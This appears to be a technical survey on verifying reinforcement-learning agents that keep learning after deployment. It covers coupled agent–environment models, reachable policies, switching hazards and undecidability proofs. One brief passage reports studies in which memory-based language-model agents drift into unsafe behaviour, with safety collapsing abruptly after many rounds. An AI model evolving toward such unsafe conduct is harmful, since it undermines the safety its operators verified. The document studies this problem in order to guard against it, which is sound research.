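# Verifying the set of all policies a learning rule can reach

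## Background: policies, learning rules and what a proof of safety covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written specification, for instance that a car never hits the vehicle ahead. Researchers now apply it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of their proofs concern the agent as it was when training stopped. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, even one update changes the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and the proof then covers only the earlier version.

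The new behaviour may be as safe as the old, but nothing guarantees it. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) adapted agents from one grid-world navigation task to another, and common methods for preserving old knowledge failed to stop the agents from losing safe behaviour they had learned. Verifying a learner therefore means proving that a property holds for every policy it can learn. Whether this is possible, and how difficult it is, depends on what the learner stores and what data it may receive.

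### Policies, parameters and learning rules

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has a reward function, which matters more for training than for safety. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the current state.

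Take a delivery robot at one end of a hall. At each step it moves either slowly or fast, with these results:

| Action | Arrives | Still at the start | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Arriving and crashing both end the trip.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or a probability distribution over actions. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine the current policy. In a neural network, θ stands for all the weights. For the robot, θ is a single number, the probability that it moves fast at any given step.

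A learning rule, or update rule, is the function that turns the current parameters and new data into the next parameters. Suppose the robot adds 0.05 to θ after every trip that ends in a fast arrival, up to a limit of 1, and otherwise leaves θ unchanged. The data source is whatever supplies the data. In this example it is the hall, but in other systems it may be a population of users, a teacher or an adversary. A frozen policy is the policy at a given moment, treated as if learning stopped then.

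The agent often cannot see the whole state. In *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto turn an MDP into a partially observable one (a POMDP) by adding a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation. Suppose the hall floor is wet on a quarter of trips, and a fast step crashes with probability 0.4 on a wet floor and never on a dry one. The average crash risk of a fast step is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, as in the table. The robot has only a sensor, which signals "wet" on 90 per cent of wet floors and 10 per cent of dry ones.

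The robot's belief is the probability distribution over states given everything it has done and observed. Before the sensor reading, it assigns probability 0.25 to a wet floor. After a "wet" signal, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75, and the risk of a fast step rises to 0.3. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applies techniques from operations research to choosing optimal actions under this kind of uncertainty. A belief contains all the relevant information in the history, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, beliefs form a continuum even when there are only two underlying states.

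### Verifying one fixed policy

With a fixed policy no choices remain, and policy and environment together form a Markov chain, which has just one distribution over next states for each state. To get the probability of moving from s to s′, one weights each action by how often the policy picks it:

P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Gross and Spieker (2024) work through an example with four states in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The action "up" leads from the first state to the second with probability 0.2, and the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, so the resulting Markov chain makes that move with probability 0.06. Their program starts at the initial state, queries the policy, adds every state that the policy's actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. A model checker, a program that explores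 all possible runs of a model, then computes the probability of reaching a bad state.

For the robot the calculation takes one line. Let x be the probability that a trip ends in a crash. The first step causes a crash with probability 0.1θ, and with probability 0.5(1 − θ) the robot is still at the start, where it faces x again:

x = 0.1θ + 0.5(1 − θ)x, which gives x = 0.2θ / (1 + θ)

Suppose the specification allows a crash on at most 5 per cent of trips, which means θ ≤ 1/3. At θ = 0.25 the risk is 4 per cent, so the policy meets the specification. One fast arrival raises θ to 0.30 and the risk to about 4.6 per cent. A second raises θ to 0.35 and the risk to about 5.2 per cent, so the robot violates the specification even though both trips went well. The proof for θ = 0.25 is still correct, but the robot no longer uses that policy.

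Small differences between policies can matter a lot. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker first ran a quick check that assumed the policy always takes its most probable action, and got a collision probability of 0. The full check covered 40,960 states, took about 22 minutes and gave a probability of 1. The less probable actions presumably explain the difference, since a small risk at every step can add up to near certainty over a long run.

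They also ran the checker on each game without a policy, leaving every action open. That check covers every possible policy, including all those a learner might reach, and took at most two seconds. But it returned a probability of 1 for every property, including collisions, because some policy will crash. A useful result about a learner has to exclude the policies that the learner cannot reach.

Their method needs discrete states and a policy without memory, one that chooses from the current state alone. Speeds and distances are continuous, so no program can list them all. The usual tool for continuous states is an invariant, a set that contains the start and that no step can leave. If the set contains no bad state, the system is safe however long it runs. For a robot that always moves slowly (θ = 0), the set {start, arrived} is such an invariant. This proof would still hold after any amount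 of learning, because only a fast arrival changes θ. For any θ above 0, every invariant includes the crash, so one can only prove a bound on the probability of a crash.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, found invariants for neural networks that control moving objects. Their program computes, step by step, the set of states the system could be in. The exact set is too complicated to handle, so they replace it with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. They use a union of polyhedra. The proof is complete when the newest set adds nothing to the earlier ones and none of them contains a bad state.

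Whether this worked depended on the shape. In one test, a network sped up or slowed down a car behind another that drove at a constant 28 metres per second, and the bad states were those with no gap between them. Boxes, which bound each variable separately, were so loose that they included crashes. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of variables, excluded crashes, but the analysis never converged because both cars' positions keep increasing. Bacci and colleagues then designed a shape that bounds the gap and ignores absolute position, and used it to prove 20 of 22 networks safe within 300 seconds each. When they added a small error to what the networks observed, the number proved safe fell to 5.

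Many tools check less than this. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether a network can pick an unsafe action for some input in a given region, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and environment through time. Step-wise tools are more mature and need no model of the environment, but a policy can pass at every step and still fail because errors build up over a long run. The survey considers only policies that have finished training.

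### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verification method is sound if every system it declares safe is safe, and complete if it declares every safe system safe. The polyhedra method is sound but incomplete. When a polyhedron touches a bad state, the system may be able to reach that state, or the over-approximation may just be too loose, so the result is inconclusive. On some systems, the program never stops. The reverse approach is to search for a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a bad state. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification. It is good at exposing faults, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

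For some questions, no method can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer on every input, and undecidable if no algorithm does. The classic undecidable question is whether a given program will ever halt. An undecidable question may still be semi-decidable, meaning some algorithm stops and answers yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no.

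Whether a system can reach a bad state is often a question of this kind. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes and a computer can work them out exactly, a program can try all runs of one step, then all runs of two, and so on. This search will find any run that reaches a bad state, because such a run gets there in finitely many steps. In general, no finite run can show that a system is safe. If reachability is undecidable for some class of systems, no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe member of the class, since running it alongside the search would decide reachability. If a system has finitely many states, the search eventually runs out of new ones, so reachability is decidable, but hidden information can still make questions about probability undecidable.

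A decidable question can still take too much time or memory to answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard question would therefore yield one for every question in NP, which is impossible unless P = NP. Marzari and colleagues point out that step-wise verification of neural networks is already NP-hard. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A question is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and every other question in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time.

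These labels describe the worst case, and particular instances can be easy. Exact methods still tend to be slow in practice. On one benchmark in the survey, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. An approximate method mapped 90.8 per cent of that region in 12.8 seconds. The partial map is helpful for debugging but would not support a claim that the remaining inputs are safe.

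### Learning before deployment and during it

In the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) give an early explanation of why continued learning makes verification harder. They distinguish offline learning, which takes place during development, from online learning, which takes place after deployment. Conventional verification assumes that a program stays the same, which is true of an offline learner once its developers freeze it. An online learner keeps changing, and some of its properties depend on data that nobody has seen yet, so each change invalidates the earlier verification.

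Van Wesel and Goodloe's example is an automatic gearbox controller. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine's speed and the current gear, and it can shift up, shift down or stay. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for every state and action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it takes a random one to explore. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose to prove only two of eight requirements before deployment: that learning converges, and that its rate of convergence has a bound. This gives little assurance, because a proof of convergence doesn't establish which policies the controller passes through on the way, and one of those could over-rev the engine.

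The other six requirements are checked once the car is running. One of them forbids shifting down in first gear. After each update, a monitor can inspect the states whose entries have changed and confirm that the preferred action is still legal. If the specification held at the start and every change passes, it holds after any number of changes. This check doesn't cover random exploration, which ignores the table, so the report also suggests intercepting illegal actions before they take effect. The limit of 6,000 revolutions per minute is harder to enforce because the monitor would need a model to predict how a gear change will affect the engine.

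Aviation regulators make the same distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system must pass safety assurance before use, which limits how often a manufacturer can update it. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so assurance has to address the learning itself. It regards this as a research topic and suggests that new rules may be necessary, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. Its European counterpart, EASA (2026), has since proposed extending its AI guidance to reinforcement learning, in a draft that was open for comment until August 2026.

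Van Wesel and Goodloe conclude from the instability of online learners that these learners have to be verified at run time. Their argument does not fully support this conclusion. They show that a proof about the current policy no longer applies once the policy changes. But a proof about the learning rule can remain valid, because the rule is usually a fixed program written before any of the data arrive. Conventional verification can be applied to the rule if the system's state includes the parameters as well as the situation in the world.

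## How learner and environment combine into one system

A fixed policy and its environment form a Markov chain over the environment's states, but once the policy can change, those states alone are no longer enough. For example, the delivery robot's chance of moving fast from the start of the hall depends on θ, which depends on how many fast arrivals it has had, and its position does not determine that number. For the process to be a Markov chain again, the state must include everything the next step depends on.

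Statisticians met this problem in adaptive samplers, which draw random samples from a probability distribution and tune their own settings as they run. *Regeneration and Fixed-Width Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2009) points out that the samples stop forming a Markov chain once the tuning starts. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) restores the Markov property by treating the current sample, the settings and any further memory as a single state, a construction that also works for a learning agent.

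### Building the coupled system

The state of the coupled system is a triple z = (s, θ, m). Here s is the state of the environment, θ the parameters, and m everything else the learner stores. One step has three parts:

1. Act: the agent draws an action a from its current policy, with probability π(a | s, θ, m).
2. Observe: the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives data about the result.
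3. Update: the learning rule U turns the old parameters, the old memory and the new data into θ′ and m′.

The probability of moving from z to z′ = (s′, θ′, m′) is then

P(z → z′) = Σₐ π(a | s, θ, m) · P(s′ | s, a) · [U(θ, m, s, a, s′) = (θ′, m′)]

The bracket equals 1 if the update produces θ′ and m′, and 0 otherwise. A random reward can count as part of s′. If the update is random, for instance because the rule trains on a random sample of old data, the bracket becomes the probability of producing θ′ and m′. In a POMDP, the policy and the learning rule can use only what the agent has observed, but s stays in the triple because a verifier must check whether the true state is bad.

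The robot needs no m, so its coupled state is just its position and θ. From the start of the hall with θ = 0.25, one step leads to:

| Next coupled state | Probability |
|---|---|
| (start, 0.25) | 0.375 |
| (arrived, 0.25) | 0.375 |
| (arrived, 0.30) | 0.225 |
| (crashed, 0.25) | 0.025 |

In the combined system, a change of policy is an ordinary transition, and the transition probabilities never change. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves the general result that if agent and environment each have finitely many internal states, together they form a finite Markov chain with the same transition probabilities at every step. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the same coupling for a partially observable environment and a controller with finite memory. A learner is such a controller with a very large memory, so the methods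 for fixed policies apply to it in principle.

They apply only if m includes everything the policy or the learning rule uses. Suppose a learner estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards it has received for that action. An average of 1 could come from one reward or from ten. If the next reward is 0, the average falls to 0.5 with one earlier reward and to about 0.91 with ten, so m must include the count. The Q-learning agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) stores a count for every state and action. It also stores the time, because it gradually discounts the future less and estimates more optimistically.

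An agent that uses a neural network has to store more than the network's weights. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of DQN, an agent that learned to play arcade games from screen images. The simplified agent stores its network's weights, the last few images, and a replay buffer of past experience that it keeps training on. A variant trains several networks and follows one at a time, so it must also store which one it is following. Many training programs also store optimiser state, such as a running average of recent updates. Two copies of DQN with identical weights but different buffers will act alike now but may act differently after the next update.

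### Agents with fixed weights and growing memory

Some agents built on language models keep their weights fixed after deployment and change only through an external memory, where they record past experience and look it up later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines two such designs. A proof that covers every possible content of the memory can treat the agent's policy as fixed, but a test of the agent with its present memory covers only that memory. What the agent retrieves later can change its action in the same situation, so writing to memory is a learning rule, and the memory belongs in m.

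For transformers, the networks behind most language models, the resemblance to learning is mathematically exact. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer block with a context produces the same output as the same block without the context after a small, specific correction to its weights. Their proof covers a simple kind of block, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind used in current models. Whether the context counts as part of θ or m is therefore partly a matter of convention. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) also accept that learning from context can count as a learning rule, but they consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent that has to explore.

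Experiments suggest that an agent's memory affects its safety. In one customer-service scenario in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the agent's safety was stable for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60. The paper attributes such abrupt changes to particular incidents in the agent's experience, so good results up to round 59 gave no warning of the collapse. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that after experimenters removed a memory that represented earlier harmful evolution, the same model behaved unsafely substantially less often when asked the same questions again.

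### Reachable parameters and reachable policies

A coupled state is reachable if some allowed run gets there from the start in finitely many steps. The reachable parameters are the values of θ that occur in reachable coupled states, and the reachable policies are the ones those values define. If the policy also depends on the memory m, θ and m define it together.

The robot starts at θ = 0.25 and can climb in steps of 0.05 to 1, which gives sixteen reachable values. Only 0.25 and 0.30 meet the specification. If a crash ends the run for good, the robot reaches 0.35 exactly when its first two fast steps succeed, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. So a robot that starts with a verified policy will usually end up with one that violates the specification.

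Different parameters often define the same policy. Behdin and Roice's paper uses the example of a small network with 32 units, one input and one output. Swapping two units along with their weights does not change the function the network computes. If all the units differ, at least 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ weight settings therefore give the same policy.

An even simpler learner shows how far the two sets can come apart. It has a safe action a and an unsafe action b, and it stores one value for each. Rewards are 0 or 1. After every action the learner moves that action's value halfway towards the reward:

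new value = (old value + reward) / 2

The values start at 1 for a and 0 for b. Suppose the learner is greedy, so it always picks the action with the higher value, and suppose it picks a if they are equal. Then it never tries b, so b's value stays at 0. After n steps, a's value can be any positive multiple of 1/2ⁿ up to 1, and it is 1/2ⁿ if every reward was 0. The learner can therefore reach infinitely many parameter values, but they all define the policy "always a". The proof takes one line because "a's value is above 0 and b's value is 0" is an invariant.

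This proof assumes exact arithmetic. A program that applies the formula above in 64-bit floating point would round a's value down to 0 after 1,075 zero rewards in a row. With a different rule for ties, it could then choose b.

Now let the learner explore, so that it occasionally picks an action at random. Three updates are enough to make b the greedy choice:

| Update | Action | Reward | Value of a | Value of b |
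|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | b, while exploring | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

From the beginning, an exploring learner sometimes takes the unsafe action. But after these three updates it takes b most of the time, and it would continue to do so even if its operators switched exploration off.

A verifier usually has to track parameters, even if only the policies matter. Merging all parameters that give the same policy would save work, but it would lose information about how the policy will change. For example, the exploring learner can reach both (1, 0) and (1, 3/4), and its greedy choice is a in both cases. After one zero reward for a, the values become (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 3/4), and the greedy choices differ.

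*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) defines a similar object for systems that modify their own learning process. This "policy-reachable envelope" is the set of all predictors that the system can come to consider. The system can still learn if and only if the whole set has bounded capacity, meaning that there is a limit on how many points its members can label in every possible way. Learning here means that a fixed amount of data is enough to get close to the best predictor in the set, whatever distribution the data come from.

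One example is a learner that separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that looks useful. Its capacity is finite at every moment, but if nothing caps the degree, the capacity of the envelope is infinite. The theorem assumes that the data come independently from one unchanging distribution, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

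### Which data a claim covers

Reachability depends on which runs one allows, and hence on the data source. A claim about a learner can cover one known environment, a family of possible environments, or any data at all. The two-action learner gives a different answer in each case:

| What can supply the data | Can b become the greedy choice if the learner is greedy? | And if it explores? |
|---|---|---|
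| One known environment, where a always pays 1 | No | No |
| Any environment where each action pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0 | No | Yes |
| Anything, including records of actions the learner never took | Yes | Yes |

In the known environment, a's value stays at 1, and b's value can approach 1 but never reach it. In the wider family, the three updates above become possible. With arbitrary data, even the greedy learner is at risk, because a teacher or attacker can feed it a record in which b gave a reward of 1, followed by two in which a gave a reward of 0.

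A family of environments must also specify whether the environment can change during a run, because a change can lead to policies that checking each environment separately would miss. Suppose both actions always give a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in another. In either environment alone, a remains the greedy choice forever, with or without exploration. But if the learner tries b once in the first environment and the run then switches to the second, two zero rewards for a make b the greedy choice.

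If we know how the environment changes, we can include the part that changes in s and again treat the environment as a single known one. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) tests Q-learning in a grid world with ten versions that differ in their walls and rewards. At each step the world switched version with probability 0.001, and the agent could not see which version was active. A verifier would add the version to s. In this world, a learner with a constant step size earned more reward than one that gradually stopped learning. This advantage is the usual reason for letting agents learn after deployment.

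Real deployments seldom come with such a model. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to deploy an update and collect data for the next one. Its data come from programmers whose habits and software libraries keep changing. Lyft's system for matching drivers to passengers also learns online, and each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available later. The coupled system accounts for this because s includes the drivers' positions, but it also needs some assumption about future demand.

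A wider scope makes a proof more robust but harder to obtain. A proof that holds for any data also holds for every family of environments and every single environment, so a developer who doesn't trust the data source should want the widest scope. However, the set of reachable policies may then include bad ones that the learner would never come near in practice. The extreme case is Gross and Spieker's check with every action left open. Even a proof that holds for any data covers only which policies the learner can acquire. Showing that those policies avoid a crash still requires a model of how the environment responds to actions.

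### Safe policies can make an unsafe run

Suppose a verifier has found every reachable policy and proved each of them safe when frozen. The learner can still fail. Consider a robot in a corridor with positions 1, 2 and 3 and a pit. It starts at position 1 and has two policies:

| Position | A moves to | B moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | the pit | 2 |

The robot moves back and forth between 1 and 2 under A alone and stays at 1 under B alone, so each policy is safe forever on its own. But if the learning rule switches policy after each step, the coupled system passes through (1, A), (2, B) and (3, A), and the next step takes the robot into the pit.

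The proof for A relies on the invariant {1, 2}, but B leaves that set. No set of safe positions is invariant under both policies. Such a set would have to contain 1, and since A can move from 1 to 2, B from 2 to 3, and A from 3 into the pit, it would also have to contain the pit.

The error is checking each policy only from position 1. A stronger condition does guarantee that the run is safe. It requires that, for every reachable coupled state (s, θ, m), the policy defined by θ and m is safe when frozen and started from s. If a run entered a bad state, the policy in force just before it first did so would have taken the same step if frozen, and so would have failed the check. The corridor learner fails this condition because A is unsafe from position 3. To apply the condition, we need to know which positions can occur with which policies. The coupled system records this, and later methods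 look for an invariant over these pairs.

A learner can also be safe even if one of its policies would be unsafe when frozen. Policy C always moves the robot forward, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 into the pit, so freezing C at the start is fatal. If the learning rule replaces C with A after the first step and then leaves A in place, the robot goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, and the run is safe. A verifier who required every reachable policy to be safe when frozen would reject this learner unnecessarily if the update is certain to happen. But if an operator pauses learning before the first step, or the update fails, the robot falls into the pit. Developers who want to be able to stop learning at any moment therefore need every reachable policy to be safe when frozen.

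Control engineers know the same effect from systems that switch between controllers. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) study a learner that picks from a finite list of stable controllers, and warn that frequent switching can still destabilise the system. A controller is stable here if the distance from the target after t steps is at most κρᵗ times the initial distance, plus an allowance for disturbances, with κ at least 1 and ρ below 1. Because κ can exceed 1, a stable controller may push the system away from the target before bringing it back.

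With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the bound after one step is 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the initial distance. If the learner switches controllers at every step, the bound doubles each time. If it keeps the same controller for three steps, the bound is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 times the initial distance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore make the learner keep each controller for longer than log κ / log(1/ρ), which is two steps here. They prove that the state then stays bounded for any sequence of choices, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the learner learns. The guarantee requires a known model and controllers already shown to be stable.

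A minimum time between switches would not make the corridor robot safe, because it can be at position 2 after any odd number of steps under A. Waiting helps with stable controllers because they all bring the system back to the same region. The corridor robot would be safe if it switched only at position 1.

Convergence of the policy does not guarantee correct behaviour in general, either. *Adaptive Gibbs samplers* (2010) describes a sampler whose settings converge to values at which a fixed sampler would work correctly. If the adjustments shrink slowly enough, the adaptive version still drifts away forever and never produces the right distribution. This sampler would pass the convergence test that van Wesel and Goodloe proposed.

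### Other formal models of a changing agent

The coupled system keeps the policy and the learning rule separate, whereas *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) combines them. In that paper's model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. This name corresponds to θ. The current policy selects its own successor, so there is no separate learning rule. An agent that always names its current policy never changes, and an agent with only one available name is an ordinary agent.

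Everitt and colleagues let a policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations. They note that by this definition Q-learning follows one policy throughout, even though its choice in a given state changes over time. The complete learner is a fixed function of its history. The definition used here describes the same behaviour as a series of smaller policies, each mapping states to actions, and the coupled system shows which of these the learner passes through.

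Everitt and colleagues were interested in whether an agent would want to change itself. They proved that the option to do so is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this depends on perfect optimisation. Let ε be the largest loss of value that the agent accepts in a single decision, and let γ be the factor by which it discounts each further step into the future. In the worst case, up to a constant factor, the loss after t steps of possible self-modification is

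min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss starts at 0.01 and by step 67 reaches the maximum of 10, which is everything the agent could have gained. Because the agent discounts the future, it treats a disastrous successor policy as a small mistake if the disaster is far enough away. Slightly wrong beliefs or goals, by contrast, cause a loss that does not grow with time. These results concern how well the agent serves its original goals. An agent can serve those goals perfectly and still violate a safety specification that they leave out.

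Abel and colleagues start from a set of simple agents called a basis, which might contain, for example, one agent for every setting of a network's weights. A learning rule uses the history so far to select the member of the basis that chooses the next action. The basis "generates" an agent in a given environment if some learning rule over the basis reproduces that agent's behaviour in every history that can occur there. The agent "reaches" the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis from then on.

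This second term differs from reachability as verifiers use it. The corridor robot passes through A and B, so both are reachable policies, but if it alternated between policies forever, it would never "reach" the basis {A, B}. Abel and colleagues call an agent that never settles a continual learner. Whether a policy is permanent matters little for safety, since one step under A was enough to put the robot in the pit.

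They also prove that every agent, even one that seems not to learn, counts as a learner relative to infinitely many bases. To show this, they number the possible histories and define two agents. One copies the original on even-numbered histories and does something else on the rest, and the other does the reverse. A rule that switches between them reproduces the original exactly. Whether an agent counts as a learner therefore depends on the chosen basis. A verifier can choose any convenient division between policy and learning rule, provided that the coupled state includes everything the agent stores.

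Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a basis generates a given set of agents, or whether an agent reaches a basis. To prove the result about generation, they build an environment that runs an arbitrary computer program and shows the agent each stage of the computation. The agent plays "continue" until it sees that the program has halted, and then plays "halt". The basis has a single member, which always plays "continue". This basis generates the agent exactly when the program never halts, so an algorithm that decided generation would also solve the halting problem. The environment does all the computing in this proof, and the agent only has to recognise that the program has halted.

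## How a learning rule can carry out any computation

In Abel and colleagues' undecidability proof, the environment does all the computing, but learning can compute too. If the parameters act as a program's memory and the updates as its steps, safety is undecidable even when the environment has finitely many states.

The proofs use Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a control with finitely many states. At each step, the symbol under the head and the control state determine which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state the control enters next. The machine stops if it enters a halting state. Any computer program can run on a Turing machine, so the halting problem is undecidable for Turing machines too.

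### Learning rules that contain a program

The proof is short if a learning rule may be any program. Sehra, Flores and Montañez (2021), in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, say that a model underfits if it holds less information about its training data than the data's complexity requires. They build a learner around an arbitrary Turing machine. The learner's training data are a single example of k random bits. Its first model predicts 0 for every input regardless of the data, so it holds no information about them. The learner then simulates the machine. If the machine halts, the learner memorises the example, and its new model holds all k bits. The learner therefore underfits forever exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that could always tell whether a learner will underfit forever would solve the halting problem.

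The same argument works for safety if the learner adopts an unsafe policy instead of memorising an example. But nobody would deploy a learner that runs an unrelated program before it changes its policy. Sehra and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out exact answers in special cases, such as algorithms with fixed capacity. One might hope that a standard rule like gradient descent is also such a case.

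### A gradient learner with two parameters

Gradient descent moves each parameter against the slope of a loss function L, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η:

x′ = x − η · L′(x)

When η = 1/2, a learner with only two parameters, x and y, can simulate any Turing machine if it stores both parameters exactly.

Suppose the machine uses the symbols 0 and 1, where 0 is also the blank, so the tape holds finitely many 1s at any time. The parameter x stores the cells to the left of the head, nearest first, as the digits of a binary fraction. If these cells are 1, 0, 1 and then blanks, x = 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. The parameter y similarly stores the cell under the head and the cells to its right. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and each has a leading digit of 1 exactly when it is at least 1/2.

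To move the head, the learner has to add and remove leading digits:

- Push (put the digit b in front): x′ = (x + b)/2
- Pop (remove the leading digit b): x′ = 2x − b

The agent has five actions. While x is below 1, it takes one of four actions, one for each combination of the leading digits of x and y. The action gives the environment these digits but not the full values of x and y. If x is 1 or more, the agent takes the fifth action, which is unsafe. The environment's state is the machine's control state. After each action, the environment looks up the instruction for that control state and the symbol under the head, enters the next control state, and returns a quadratic loss for each parameter.

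We can find the losses by working backwards from the updates. With η = 1/2, a gradient step gives x′ = x − L′(x)/2. For a push this must equal (x + b)/2:

L′(x) = x − b, so L(x) = (x − b)²/2

For a pop it must equal 2x − b:

L′(x) = −2(x − b), so L(x) = −(x − b)²

The push loss has its minimum at b, and the step moves x halfway to b. The pop loss has its maximum at b, and the step doubles x's distance from b.

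Each instruction of the machine now takes one gradient step. Let c be the symbol under the head, c′ the symbol that replaces it, and a the leading digit of x:

| Head moves | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (x + c′)/2 | 2y − c |
| Left | 2x − a | (y + a + (c′ − c)/2)/2 |

The bottom-right formula replaces c with c′ and pushes a in front of it at the same time. It has the form of a push with a + (c′ − c)/2 in place of b, so the push loss works here too. Three instructions in a row might look like this:

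| Instruction | Cells left of the head, nearest first | Cell under the head, then those to its right | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Write 0, move right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Write 1, move left | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Write 1, move left | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 7/8 |

Once the machine halts, the environment returns the loss (x − 2)² for x. Its slope is 2(x − 2), so the next step sets x to exactly 2, and from then on the agent always takes the unsafe action. Before then, x and y both stay below 1. The learner therefore reaches an unsafe policy if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will.

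The question is undecidable even though this learner has only five policies and the environment is finite, deterministic and fully known. It remains undecidable even if the environment is the same in every case. A universal Turing machine runs whatever program is on its tape, so if the environment holds the control of such a machine, only the two starting numbers need to differ from case to case. Clipping the parameters to a bounded range doesn't make the question decidable either, since they never leave the unit square before the machine halts.

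The question is difficult because the data follow one particular program. If the losses could arrive in any order, (x − 2)² could come first, so the unsafe policy would be reachable from every start and the question would be trivial.

### Why the pop needs a concave loss

The environment sees only leading digits, so it must return the same loss for any two values of x that share one. A pop then has to double the distance between those values. A gradient step multiplies small differences in x by

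1 − η · L″(x)

This factor equals 2 only if L″(x) = −1/η, so the loss must curve downwards, whatever the learning rate. If the loss is convex and its curvature is at most 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the step can never move two values farther apart.

Large steps can get around this. With η = 1/2, the convex loss 3(x − b/3)² gives x′ = −(2x − b). The step overshoots the minimum and lands on the popped value with its sign reversed. The environment could keep track of the sign, and the policy could read the digit from the size of x. The construction therefore doesn't require a concave loss, but it still needs steps that increase differences between parameters, which contractive updates exclude. Neural network updates are not contractive in general, because the losses usually curve downwards in some directions.

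### Training a network as a computation

In the two-parameter example, the environment chooses a new loss at every step. Ordinary training uses one loss function and one dataset throughout, but the network's design can supply the program instead. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) proves this as a positive result about training. If some algorithm can find good weights for a network, a larger network can be built around that network so that gradient descent finds the same weights. It does so by tracing a Turing machine that runs the algorithm, and training takes one step more than the machine does.

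The construction confines some of the weights to a simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each corner of the simplex, where one of these weights is 1 and the rest are 0, represents a state of the machine. Welper shapes the loss with "barriers" and "slides" so that the best descent direction from a corner leads to the corner for the machine's next state. Training uses a version of gradient descent that stays within the simplex. With a step size of 1, it moves straight from one corner to the next.

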